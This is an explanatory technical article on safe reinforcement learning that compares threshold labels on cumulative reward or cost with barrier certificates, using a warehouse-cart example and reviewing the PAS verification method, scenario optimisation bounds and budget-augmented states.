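# Labelling agent trajectories as safe or unsafe by a threshold on cumulative reward or cost

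## Returns, thresholds and barrier certificates

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. An agent trained for reward alone can also do damage, so engineers need a way to tell its safe runs from its unsafe ones. The easiest way is to sum the rewards, or the damage, over a whole run and compare the sum with a threshold. A barrier certificate, which comes from control theory, is a mathematical proof that a system never leaves a safe region. It is stronger than a threshold label but much harder to obtain. Threshold labels are easy to collect in large numbers, so researchers have tried to use them to build certificates, or something close to them.

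### Markov decision processes, returns and costs

The agent's situation is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to each state. An agent that starts in an initial state and follows its policy to the end produces a sequence of states and actions called a trajectory, or episode.

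The running example is a warehouse cart driving towards the edge of a loading dock. Its state is (x, v), where x is the distance to the edge in metres and v is the speed in metres per step. At each step the controller raises the speed by 1, keeps it, or lowers it by 1 (never below zero), and the cart then rolls forward by the new speed. It starts at rest, 12 metres from the edge. The reward is 1 per metre covered.

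The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The return is the plain sum when γ = 1, and a smaller γ gives later rewards less weight. At γ = 0.9, a reward fifty steps away counts for about half a percent of its original value.

Safe reinforcement learning usually adds a second signal, the cost, which is positive when something harmful happens and zero otherwise. The episodic cost C is the sum of these costs along the trajectory. For the cart, let the cost be 1 for each step at speed 3 or more, and 10 for going over the edge, which ends the episode. A limit on C is called a budget. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an electric car as an example, with the energy used as the cost and the energy the battery holds before the next charging station as the budget.

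### Two labelling rules

Two natural rules turn these sums into a trajectory label. Under the return rule, a trajectory is unsafe if its return falls below a threshold θ. Under the cost rule, it is unsafe if its episodic cost exceeds a budget d. The three five-step cart trajectories below use θ = 6, d = 1 and no discounting.

| Trajectory | Speed at each step | Final state (x, v) | Return | Episodic cost | Return rule | Cost rule |
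|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late sprint | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | (2, 3) | 10 | 1 | safe | safe |
| Early sprint | 1, 2, 3, 3, 2 | (1, 2) | 11 | 2 | safe | unsafe |
| Crawl | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | (9, 0) | 3 | 0 | unsafe | safe |

The return rule labels the crawl unsafe even though it harms nobody, because this reward measures progress. The early sprint has the highest return of the three trajectories and is the only one that exceeds the speeding budget. Changing θ would not fix this, because a rule that labels returns below θ unsafe cannot label the highest-return trajectory unsafe without labelling the others unsafe too.

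A threshold on return and a threshold on cumulative cost give the same labels when the reward is minus the cost at every step and both sums use the same discount. The return G then equals −C, where C is the cumulative cost, so C exceeds a threshold d exactly when G falls below −d. The rules also match without discounting if each step's reward is a constant a minus k times its cost, with k positive, and every trajectory has the same number of steps T. The matching return threshold is then aT − kd. If lengths vary, so does aT, and the two rules can give different labels.

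Even within the return rule, the label depends on the discount factor as well as the threshold. With θ = 8, the late sprint is safe under its undiscounted return of 10, but unsafe at γ = 0.9, where its return is about 7.85.

In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) argue for labelling whole trajectories, rather than marking certain states as forbidden, because some harms exist only in the sequence of states. Their example is a vehicle whose average speed over some period exceeds a limit, so no single moment is the violation. The cart's speeding budget works the same way. It allows one step at speed 3 but not a second. Because the speed is the same at both steps, (x, v) alone can't show whether the cart has exceeded the budget, and the state must also record how much of the budget is left.

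### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate concerns states. The property behind it is forward invariance: a set of states is forward invariant if a system that starts in the set stays in it. Suppose a policy is fixed, so that each state s has a definite next state s′. A barrier certificate is then a function B that gives each state a number and meets three conditions, which Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, state in nearly this form:

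1. B(s) ≥ 0 for every initial state.
2. B(s) < 0 for every unsafe state.
3. If B(s) ≥ 0, then B(s′) ≥ 0.

Safety follows by induction. B is at least 0 at the start, by condition 1, and whenever B is at least 0, it is still at least 0 one step later, by condition 3. B is therefore at least 0 after any number of steps. Since B is negative in every unsafe state, by condition 2, the system never reaches one. The set where B is at least 0 is the barrier region, and condition 3 is equivalent to this region being forward invariant.

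For the cart, let "unsafe" mean over the edge (x < 0), and let the policy be an emergency brake that lowers the speed by 1 at every step until the cart stands still. From speed v the cart still rolls (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 metres. That suggests B(x, v) = x − v(v − 1)/2, the distance to spare once the cart has stopped. Condition 2 holds because the subtracted term is never negative. For condition 3, one step of braking from a moving cart leads to speed v − 1 and distance x − (v − 1), and there

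B = x − (v − 1) − (v − 1)(v − 2)/2 = x − v(v − 1)/2,

which is the old value again. At rest nothing changes either. So the brake is safe from every initial state with B ≥ 0. A cart 12 metres from the edge at speed 5, for instance, has B = 2 and comes to rest with exactly 2 metres left.

One line of algebra has covered infinitely many trajectories of unlimited length. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, describe this as the whole point of such certificates, which replace a condition on all trajectories with a condition on single points of the state space. The hard part is now checking condition 3, which must hold at every state of the barrier region, visited or not, and the check requires a model of how the system moves. Luo and Ma, whose agent has to learn its model, require more than condition 3. Their model predicts a range of possible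 next states, and B must be at least 0 on the worst of them. They still do not offer an end-to-end formal guarantee, because they use neural networks for both the model and the certificate.

The method dates from 2004, when Prajna and Jadbabaie's *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* applied it to systems that mix continuous motion with discrete jumps, such as a machine under digital control. Prajna had already used the term in work on testing models against data. Most verification methods of the time computed the set of all states the system could reach, which is hard for nonlinear motion. A barrier certificate makes that computation unnecessary. If polynomials describe the system, a computer can search for a polynomial certificate using semidefinite programming, a standard kind of optimisation.

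Prajna and Jadbabaie reverse the signs used above, so B is at most 0 on the initial states and positive on the unsafe ones. Because time is continuous, the third condition concerns a rate of change. Wherever B equals 0, it must not be increasing along the motion. As printed, this condition can hold even when B becomes positive. For example, if a point moves to the right at constant speed and B(x) = x³, the rate of change of B at x = 0 is zero, which satisfies the condition, yet B goes from negative to positive. Their second version, in which B may not increase anywhere, excludes this case. So does requiring the slope of B to be nonzero on the boundary, as *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) does.

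Ames and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics to 1942, when Mitio Nagumo published a paper in German giving a condition for a set to be invariant under a differential equation. Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated the paper into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. Mathematicians rediscovered the condition around 1970, and the barrier certificates of the 2000s seem to have been another independent rediscovery.

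A control barrier function extends the idea to a system whose actions are still to be chosen. Condition 3 is weakened to require only that from every state with B ≥ 0, *some* action leads to a state with B ≥ 0. The cart's function qualifies because braking is always available. The function also shows which actions at each state keep B ≥ 0. At (5, 2), where B = 4, speeding up leads to (2, 3) with B = −1, while keeping the speed leads to (3, 2) with B = 2. A controller that blocks actions leading to B < 0 and lets the learned policy choose among the rest keeps the cart on the dock.

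In continuous time, Ames and colleagues require that some action keep the rate of change of B at or above −α(B), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. B may therefore fall quickly far inside the safe set, only slowly near the boundary, and not at all at the boundary. Earlier versions were needlessly strict because they forbade B to fall anywhere, so a cart with the whole dock in front of it could not give up any of its margin.

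### From a finished trajectory to a state

Both rules labelled the late sprint "safe". It ended at (2, 3), where B = −1. From there, even full braking takes the cart to (0, 2) and then over the edge to (−1, 1). A state like (2, 3) is irrecoverable, meaning that it is not yet unsafe but no action can prevent an unsafe state. If the recording had continued for two more steps, the episodic cost would have been 11 and the cost rule would have labelled the sprint "unsafe". The return would have risen to 13, so the return rule would still have labelled it "safe".

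The early sprint is the opposite case. It broke the speeding budget but ended at (1, 2), where B = 0 and the brake can still stop the cart exactly at the edge. The label and the certificate disagree partly because the budget covers speeding and this certificate covers only the edge. Some disagreement would remain even if both covered the same harm, because the label summarizes a completed trajectory, while the certificate concerns what can still happen from a given state.

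To get from labels to a certificate, one therefore has to label individual states using the labels on whole trajectories. This requires guessing, because trajectories labelled unsafe pass through many harmless states, and those labelled safe may contain irrecoverable states if the recording stopped early enough. Every trajectory of the cart, for example, begins at (12, 0), whether it is labelled safe or unsafe. Prashant and Easwaran mark the states before a violation as unsafe to a degree that depends on the trajectory's probability, and then fit a barrier function to the result. This seems reasonable, but it provides statistical evidence about condition 3, not a proof.

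A method that learns what is unsafe by comparing good trajectories with bad ones also needs examples of bad ones. Luo and Ma report that earlier methods of this type needed at least 80 unsafe trajectories on the inverted pendulum, a simple balancing task. A model-based certificate can avoid this need. Their own method, which learns a certificate from a model of the motion, had no violations in training on the tasks they tried.

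### Three meanings of a safe policy

"Safe" can describe a single trajectory, a policy that is safe on average, or a policy that is safe with high probability, and the literature does not always distinguish these meanings.

Labelling a trajectory safe means only that its own episodic cost was within the budget, C ≤ d. A reckless policy sometimes produces such trajectories by luck, so the label does not show that the policy is safe.

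A policy is safe on average if its expected episodic cost is within the budget, E[C] ≤ d. In a constrained Markov decision process, the standard model of safe reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its expected return subject to this limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a technical reason for the model's popularity, which is that expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected return, so the same algorithms can handle both. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, go further and keep the expected cost within budget in every episode of training, with high probability. This guarantee applies to the expected cost of each policy the agent tries, so the actual cost of any single episode may still exceed the budget.

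In a small example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), the agent at each step either goes left, for one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or goes right and ends the episode. If the expected damage may be at most 5, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Its average damage is exactly 5, but the chance of six or more lefts in a row is (5/6)⁶, so about 33 percent of episodes exceed the limit, and one in six does no damage at all. A policy that goes left exactly five times and then stops has the same average return and the same average damage, so it meets the constraint equally well, but its damage never exceeds 5.

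The remaining statement is that a policy is unsafe with probability at most ε, or P(C > d) ≤ ε. Here P(C > d) is the violation probability, the chance that a new trajectory of the policy gets the label "unsafe". When the harm is entering a forbidden region, as it often is, a trajectory is unsafe if any of its states is in that region. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare this requirement with the one on expected cost and note that the two are not equivalent. The left-or-right agent meets the requirement on expected cost but fails the one on violation probability. A policy that does no damage in 99 episodes out of 100 and 1,000 units in the other can do the reverse. With a budget of 5, its violation probability is only 1 percent, but its average damage is 10.

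Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers*, object to the average for a related reason. When cost is summed over a trajectory, low cost at other moments can offset a visit to the unsafe region. This is appropriate for a battery or a noise limit, but not for a collision.

A stricter limit on the expected cost also limits the probability of a violation. Since costs are never negative, Markov's inequality guarantees that an expected cost of at most εd keeps the probability of violating the budget d at or below ε. Wachi and colleagues give the version for forbidden regions, in which the probability of ever entering one is at most the expected number of steps spent there. Such bounds can be very loose. The inequality guarantees that the left-or-right agent violates a budget of 5 at most 5 percent of the time only if its average damage is at most 0.25,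 and at that average the true violation probability is below 0.01 percent. An average of about 1.5 would have been enough. Because the average damage in this example is also the average reward, the agent gives up five sixths of the reward it could have earned. The bound is exact if the episode ends at the first violation and the cost is 1 for that violation and 0 for everything else, because the expected cost then equals the violation probability.

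When the motion is random, Condition 3 is usually too strict, because a rare gust or slip can carry the system out of almost any region. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* therefore replaces the proof that the system never reaches the unsafe set with an upper bound on the probability that it does. Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a bound of this type for a function B that is never negative and is small where the system is safe. Suppose B is at most η at the start and at least ν on the unsafe states, and rises by at most c per step in expectation. Then the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is at most (η + cT)/ν. This again follows from Markov's inequality, because the expected value of B is at most η + cT, so B can have reached ν in only a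 limited share of cases. With η = 1, ν = 100 and c = 0.02, the bound is 5 percent for 200 steps and 21 percent for 1,000. The bound holds for all time only if c = 0, in which case it is 1 percent.

Computing the bound requires the expected change in B from every state, and finding that again takes a model or a lot of data. Running the policy many times and taking the fraction of trajectories labelled unsafe gives an estimate of the violation probability without a model.

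## Verifying a trained policy from labelled runs

The share of unsafe trajectories in a sample can be misleadingly low. A policy that fails once in 1,000 trajectories has a 90 percent chance of getting through 100 of them without a failure. An engineer approving the policy therefore needs an upper limit on the violation probability that allows for luck in the sample, and ideally also a region of states in which the policy is safe. Singh and Easwaran (2024), in *PAS* ("probably approximate safety"), try to provide both for a trained policy. The method needs only a simulator that runs the policy and returns a cost at every step, without a model of the motion or a list of unsafe states.

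### How PAS works

The user chooses a budget α and a small error probability β. The method then has five steps:

1. Run the policy N times from randomly drawn initial states and record the trajectories.
2. Add up the discounted cost of each trajectory and label it unsafe if the sum exceeds α. Let k be the number of unsafe trajectories.
3. Discard those k trajectories.
4. Fit a barrier function to the other N − k.
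5. Compute a bound ε on the violation probability from N, k and β.

The barrier function in step 4 is linear, B(s) = w·s + b, where the weights w and the constant b are fitted. Its barrier region at first covers only the initial states. The algorithm searches all recorded transitions that start inside the region for the next state where B is lowest. If B is negative there, the algorithm adjusts w and b slightly to raise B at that state, then repeats the search. The region grows until no recorded transition leaves it or the iterations run out.

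The bound in step 5, capped at 1, is

ε = (1/N) · [k + L + √(L² + 2kL)], with L = ln(1/β).

Singh and Easwaran use N = 10,000 and β = 0.00001, which makes L about 11.5. If none of the trajectories is unsafe, ε is about 0.0023. If 100 are unsafe, ε is about 0.016, made up of the observed share of 0.010 and an allowance for sampling error. The allowance shrinks as the sample grows. With 1 percent of trajectories unsafe, ε is 0.041 for N = 1,000, 0.019 for N = 5,000 and about 0.016 for N = 10,000. This fits Singh and Easwaran's observation that their results hardly change beyond 5,000 trajectories.

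The next trajectory exceeds the budget with probability at most ε. This bound can be false if the N trajectories already drawn were unrepresentative enough, but the probability of drawing such a sample is at most β.

### The scenario theorem

Singh and Easwaran take their bound from scenario optimisation, a method for choosing a design under uncertain constraints. The designer draws a random sample of constraints, finds the best design that satisfies them, and asks how likely that design is to violate a new one. Campi and Garatti (2010), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, bound this probability when the designer also discards some of the sampled constraints.

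In one example, the design is the narrowest strip around a cubic curve that contains 2,000 random points. Each point is one constraint, and the design has five variables, four for the curve and one for the width. The strip containing all the points is 6.08 wide, and a new point falls outside it with probability at most 0.017. Removing 90 outlying points narrows the strip to 2.06 but raises the bound on that probability to 0.097.

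For a design with m variables, the theorem guarantees a violation probability of at most ε, with confidence 1 − β, whenever

C(k+m−1, k) · Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1−ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k + m − 1 and C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. The sum is the chance of seeing at most k + m − 1 violations in N trials if each has probability ε. The number of variables matters because a design with m variables can be adjusted to fit about m constraints exactly, so those constraints are weak evidence about new ones. The factor in front is the price of choosing which constraints to discard after seeing them.

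The theorem has three main assumptions. Each constraint must be convex, meaning that if two designs satisfy it, so does any weighted average of them. Any finite set of constraints must leave exactly one best design. The final design must violate every discarded constraint. *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (2020) points out that this third assumption considerably narrows the choice of discarding rule, which Campi and Garatti's introduction describes as arbitrary. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) instead requires that a subset of the kept constraints already determines the design, and warns that an arbitrary discarding rule may not meet this condition either.

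### Results on three tasks

Singh and Easwaran tested PAS on three simulated tasks. In the navigation task, an agent has to reach a goal without entering an ellipse. In mountain car, an underpowered car has to climb a hill, and positions below −0.95 are unsafe. In cart-pole, a cart balances a pole, and positions below −1 or above 1 are unsafe. An unsafe step costs 10 in the first two tasks and 5 in cart-pole. The cart-pole reward combines 1 point per step for balancing with the penalty for unsafe positions, but PAS labels runs using only the cost.

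For each task they trained two policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and stopped training one of them early. They call the two policies "unsafe" and "safe". The table gives their results for α = 20 and N = 10,000. The safety probability is 1 − ε, and the overlap is the number of states in both the barrier region and the unsafe region.

| Task | Policy | Training steps | Safety probability | Overlap |
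|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | stopped early | 100,000 | 0.333 | 54,641 |
| Navigation | fully trained | 500,000 | 0.997 | 2,431 |
| Mountain car | stopped early | 1 million | 0.303 | 11,218 |
| Mountain car | fully trained | 5 million | 0.824 | 9,433 |
| Cart-pole | stopped early | 300,000 | 0.141 | 16,287 |
| Cart-pole | fully trained | 1 million | 0.984 | 783 |

(For the last entry, the paper's text gives 0.987 instead of 0.984.) The longer-trained policy scores higher every time, as expected. Solving the formula for k shows that a safety probability of 0.997 corresponds to about 4 unsafe trajectories in 10,000, 0.984 to about 100, and 0.824 to about 1,560. So the "safe" mountain-car policy exceeded its budget in roughly one run out of six.

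The bound is correct only if k includes every unsafe trajectory. Singh and Easwaran show this by deliberately entering smaller values. With k = 100, the early-stopped navigation policy appears very safe at every budget they tried, although thousands of its trajectories were unsafe. They say that such values are wrong. One figure in this experiment seems to be a mistake. For α = 30, they report up to 6,000 unsafe trajectories and a safety probability of about 0.72, but 6,000 would give 0.36, and 0.72 corresponds to about 2,500.

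All of these probabilities concern the budget, and a trajectory can enter the unsafe region without exceeding the budget. At 10 per unsafe step and α = 20, the budget allows two unsafe steps even without discounting, and in cart-pole it allows four. Discounting makes the label more lenient towards late unsafe steps. At γ = 0.99, an agent that first enters the unsafe region at step 100 can stay for five steps and still total less than 20. The 0.997 for navigation is therefore the probability that a run spends little or no time in the ellipse. To bound the probability of entering it at all, one would set α = 0.

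The bound also applies only to the simulator and to initial states drawn the same way as those in the sample. If the real machine behaves differently from the simulator, its violation probability may be higher than ε.

### Why the barrier regions contain unsafe states

A barrier region is supposed to exclude the unsafe states, but all six regions in the table include some. The overlap counts are hard to compare because they depend on how many states the agent visited. In mountain car, the overlap is nearly as large for the fully trained policy as for the other policy.

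PAS keeps only two of the three conditions for a barrier certificate, the one on the initial states and the one on invariance. Singh and Easwaran drop the third, which requires B to be negative on the unsafe states, because they assume that nobody has a list of those states. Without this condition, a function that equals 1 everywhere would qualify. Its barrier region is the whole state space, which no trajectory can leave, so meeting the other two conditions does not show that a policy is safe.

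The two remaining conditions force the barrier region to overlap the unsafe region. Every kept trajectory starts inside the barrier region, and if the fit succeeds, no recorded transition leaves it, so it contains every state of every kept trajectory. If one of these trajectories spent two steps in the unsafe region, those two states are in the barrier region too. Adding the missing condition would make the fit impossible, unless the user also lowered the budget until no kept trajectory entered the unsafe region.

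The warehouse cart shows the same problem with an irrecoverable state. The late sprint stayed within its speeding budget, so PAS would keep it. The barrier region would then have to contain (12, 0), (11, 1), (9, 2), (7, 2), (5, 2) and (2, 3). From (2, 3), the cart goes over the edge whatever it does.

PAS counts every state on a safe trajectory as belonging in the region, while the states on an unsafe trajectory have no effect on the fit. If 99 unsafe trajectories and one safe one pass through the same state, that state ends up inside the region.

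The linear shape is also a problem in cart-pole, where Singh and Easwaran use a barrier with two parameters. B therefore depends only on the cart's position, and the region is everything to one side of a point, so it always extends into one of the two unsafe zones. They report a segment with two ends only because they plot the range of states that the agent visited.

Finally, the invariance is checked only on recorded transitions, so a new trajectory may leave the region. The bound ε does not limit the chance of this, because it is about cost. It also does not apply to a run that starts at an arbitrary point of the region, because the kept trajectories may have passed through that point rarely, or at the very end.

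### Does the theorem apply?

In Singh and Easwaran's optimisation problem, the budget applies only to costs incurred inside the barrier region, so whether a trajectory satisfies the constraint depends on the barrier's parameters, w and b. This constraint isn't convex, so the average of two barriers that satisfy it can violate it. Take a cart-pole trajectory with three steps to the left of −1 and three to the right of 1, each with a cost of 5 and no discounting. The barrier B = x + 0.5 includes only the steps on the right, which cost 15 in total and are within the budget of 20. The barrier B = −x + 0.5 includes only the steps on the left, which also cost 15. The average of the two barriers is B = 0.5, which includes all six steps, and their total cost of 30 exceeds the budget.

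The assumption of a unique best design also fails, because the objective is to maximize the lowest value of B, and increasing b always raises it. The algorithm returns an answer only because it stops adjusting once no recorded transition leaves the region.

The bound still holds because PAS labels the trajectories by their total cost in step 2, before there is any barrier. Each new trajectory of the policy is unsafe with some fixed probability p, so k is the number of failures in N independent trials. The standard exact upper limit for p comes from the theorem's inequality with m = 1, where the factor in front is 1 and the sum ends at k. Replacing the sum with a standard approximation, the Chernoff bound, gives exactly the formula PAS uses. The exact limit is lower, at 0.0012 instead of 0.0023 for k = 0 and 0.0149 instead of 0.0161 for k = 100. The cost inside a region is never more than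 the total cost, so the limit also holds for the restricted cost, whatever the region.

The safety probabilities in the table are sound, but they don't depend on the barrier, so skipping steps 3 and 4 would give the same values.

If the constraint did depend on the barrier, as in a true scenario problem, the formula would give too small an ε. Singh and Easwaran use five parameters for navigation and two for the other tasks. With 100 discarded trajectories, the theorem would require an ε of about 0.0192 for navigation and 0.0163 for the other tasks, instead of 0.0161.

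The barrier would matter if the constraint required every state in a trajectory to lie in the region. For a recorded trajectory, this constraint is a list of inequalities B(s) ≥ 0, each linear in w and b, so it is convex. If the objective picked out a single smallest region and the discarding rule met the third assumption, the theorem would limit the chance that a new trajectory ever leaves the region. This would be a statistical form of invariance, but a safety guarantee would still require the condition on unsafe states.

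### General labels and two barriers

Prashant and Easwaran extend PAS by replacing the budget with a general label U, which is 1 for a safe trajectory and −1 for an unsafe one. This lets the method cover harms such as a high average speed, which can't be detected from any single state. They don't fix how U is assigned, so it could come from a threshold on return or cost, or from a person's judgment. However, their experiments start from a chosen set of unsafe states, so they don't show how well the method handles harms that can only be detected across a sequence of states.

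They also fit two barriers instead of one, using compressed observations. A variational autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress its input and reconstruct it, turns each camera image into a short list of numbers called a latent state, and similar images tend to get similar latent states. Both barriers are linear functions of the latent state. The inner barrier starts from the initial states and grows outward using the trajectories labelled safe, while the outer one starts from nearly the whole latent space and shrinks inward.

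Prashant and Easwaran call the states between the two barriers "tentatively unsafe" and use them for further training. If the simulator can start from any state, an expert can place the agent in one of them. Otherwise, the method picks latent states near the tentatively unsafe ones, converts them back into ordinary states, and looks up which initial states led to them in the recorded trajectories. Training then continues from those initial states. This seems a sensible way to use labels even if the barriers prove nothing, because it gives the agent more practice where some of its runs were safe and others unsafe.

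Training began with 100,000 episodes of PPO, followed by another 100,000 with one of seven methods. The baselines were plain PPO, PPO with a fifth of its actions chosen at random, PPO with noise added to the motion, and three published methods that generate training situations (CoDE, genetic curriculum and curriculum adversarial training). The tasks were CartPole and Ant, in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. The table gives ε₁ for the inner barrier and ε₂ for the outer one, with N = 1,000 and an error probability of 0.001.

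| Training | Ant: ε₁, ε₂ | CartPole: ε₁, ε₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 0.11, 0.41 | 0.21, 0.48 |
| Retraining between the barriers | 0.09, 0.18 | 0.10, 0.15 |
| Plain PPO | 0.20, 0.45 | 0.21, 0.43 |
| PPO with random actions | 0.22, 0.48 | 0.19, 0.52 |
| PPO with noisy motion | 0.12, 0.51 | 0.12, 0.51 |
| CoDE | 0.08, 0.29 | 0.15, 0.29 |
| Genetic curriculum | 0.14, 0.45 | 0.06, 0.24 |
| Curriculum adversarial training | 0.09, 0.24 | 0.10, 0.19 |

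Retraining between the barriers gives the lowest ε₂ and the smallest gap on both tasks, but CoDE gives a slightly lower ε₁ on Ant, as does the genetic curriculum on CartPole. The average reward, scaled between 0 and 1, rose from 0.62 to 0.94 on Ant and from 0.80 to 0.96 on CartPole, about the same as with the best baselines.

Prashant and Easwaran present ε₁ and ε₂ as lower and upper bounds on the violation probability, but their method does not seem to support this. They compute both from one formula, which always gives at least k/N, the observed share of unsafe trajectories. A lower bound that allows for sampling error would have to be below k/N.

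There is also a problem with the counts. Both barriers use the same 1,000 trajectories, and U labels each one safe or unsafe. If k₁ counts one group and k₂ the other, as the algorithm suggests, the two add up to 1,000 and ε₁ + ε₂ must be at least 1, but the largest sum in the table is 0.71. If both count the unsafe group, ε₁ and ε₂ should be equal. The description evidently omits something about how ε₂ was obtained, so the gap between the two is better read as a score for comparing training methods than as a confidence interval.

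The formula is itself faulty. With m parameters and error probability δ, it is

ε ≥ (1/N) · [k + m − 1 + √(2(k + m − 1) ln(1/δ))].

For one parameter and no unsafe trajectories, this wrongly gives ε = 0, which would mean that a finite number of clean runs proves a policy perfectly safe. A policy that fails once in 10,000 runs still has a 90 percent chance of a clean record over 1,000. For 1,000 runs and δ = 0.001, the theorem gives an ε of about 0.0069.

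Campi and Garatti derive an explicit formula that has the unknown quantity εN under the square root, where the 2026 formula has k + m − 1. Their formula also has a logarithmic term, missing from the 2026 formula, that grows with the number of parameters. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a short conference version of the paper, Prashant and Easwaran attribute the 2026 formula to *PAS* and to an earlier paper on hybrid systems. But the formula in *PAS* is different and gives a positive ε when k = 0.

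How much the error matters depends on what ε is used for. Suppose 100 of 1,000 trajectories are unsafe and the latent state has 20 numbers, so the barrier has 21 parameters. The 2026 formula gives an ε of 0.16, and the theorem gives 0.25. If ε only has to bound the share of unsafe trajectories, the number of parameters doesn't matter and the correct value is 0.13, so the formula overestimates it. When almost no trajectories are unsafe, as one hopes before deployment, and the barrier has few parameters, the formula's value is too low for either use.

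### Sampling transitions instead of trajectories

The alternative is to apply the statistics to single steps of the motion instead of whole trajectories. *Probably Approximate Safety Verification of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2019) uses linear programming to compute barrier certificates from independently sampled states. It uses no trajectory labels, and its guarantee has no time limit.

In *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) assume that the engineer knows the equations of motion but has only a sample of the random disturbances, not their distribution. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the learning-theory term that PAS echoes.) They keep the condition that PAS drops, so their barrier function h can't be positive outside the safe set.

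Wu and colleagues also avoid the convexity problem. The usual invariance condition is that if h is positive now, it is positive at the next step, and if-then conditions of this kind are generally not convex in the parameters. They instead require h at the next state to be at least γ times h at the present one, where γ is here a fixed number between 0 and 1 (0.99 in their experiments), not a discount factor. This condition implies the usual one and is stricter, because it also restricts states where h is negative. If h is a polynomial, the new condition is linear in its coefficients, so the scenario theorem applies.

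Each sampled disturbance gives one constraint, which must hold at every state of the safe set at once. For a barrier with m coefficients, M samples are enough if

M ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + m).

With confidence 1 − δ, a system that starts anywhere in the barrier region stays there for the next step with probability at least 1 − ε, and for T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ. A degree-four polynomial in two variables has 15 coefficients, so ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 require 4,382 samples. The guaranteed probability of staying in the region is then 95 percent for five steps but only 37 percent for 100. Raising the 100-step guarantee to 95 percent would take about 85,000 samples.

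PAS needs far fewer runs. By its formula, 277 runs are enough for a 95 percent guarantee at the same confidence if all of them are safe, however long they are. But this guarantee covers only runs of the sampled length from the sampled initial states, while the guarantee from Wu and colleagues covers every state in the region.

In their tests on a two-variable polynomial system, a barrier that had to withstand every possible disturbance covered 45 percent of the safe set, while the sampled version covered 65 percent at ε = 0.01. On a predator-prey model, the worst-case method found no region and the sampled one found a region covering about 73 percent. On a jet engine model, the sampled method also found no region, for any ε up to 0.99. When no good barrier exists, an empty region is less dangerous than one that includes unsafe states, because the engineer can see that the method has failed.

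The guarantee of (1 − ε)ᵀ covers only T steps. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) removes this limit in two parts. It first uses the equations of motion to compute a robust invariant set. Once the system enters this set, no possible disturbance can make it leave, so it stays safe forever. The paper then uses sampled disturbances to bound the probability that the system reaches the set safely within a certain number of steps.

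They also prove that if the motion is continuous, the safe set is closed and bounded, and the random disturbances can come arbitrarily close to any value in a known closed and bounded range, then a system has a positive chance of staying safe forever only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set. Labelled runs can't show that such a set exists, because every run ends after finitely many steps.

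## Tracking the remaining budget as part of the state

PAS labelled whole trajectories but fitted its barrier to single states, so a trajectory's label could conflict with the barrier's classification of its states. Including the unspent budget in the state can prevent this. A trajectory is then within budget exactly when it never enters a certain set of states, which is the kind of statement a barrier certificate proves.

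### From a sum to a set of states

Let z be the unspent budget. It starts at d, and each step lowers it by the cost of that step:

z₀ = d, zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ.

If costs are never negative, the episodic cost C is within the budget d exactly when the remaining budget z never falls below 0. The cost so far never exceeds C, so z is always at least d − C, which is at least 0 if C ≤ d. If C > d, the cost so far exceeds d at some step, and z is negative from then on.

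With discounting, the cost at step t lowers the unspent budget by γᵗcₜ. This update depends on t, so the agent would also need a clock. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, avoid the clock by dividing the unspent budget at step t by γᵗ, which gives

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ.

Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign of z, so the proof still holds. The unspent budget now grows at every step because later costs count for less. With a budget of 20, a cost of 10 per violation and γ = 0.9, two violations in the first two steps leave z at about 1.2, so a third one straight away would exceed the budget. After 20 steps without a violation, z has grown to more than 10, and a third violation would stay within the budget.

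In the enlarged state space, the unsafe set consists of all states (s, z) with z < 0, whatever s is. This works for any harm that a sum of costs can express.

### A barrier function of state and budget

The simplest candidate, B = z, fails condition 3, because z can be positive now and negative after the next step. The agent must keep some of its budget for costs that it can no longer avoid. Let k(s) be the lowest total cost that the agent can guarantee from state s onward, without discounting. Then

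B(s, z) = z − k(s)

is a control barrier function. It is negative whenever z is, because k is never negative. The action that achieves k(s) incurs some cost c and leads to a state where k is at most k(s) − c, so z and k fall together and B does not decrease.

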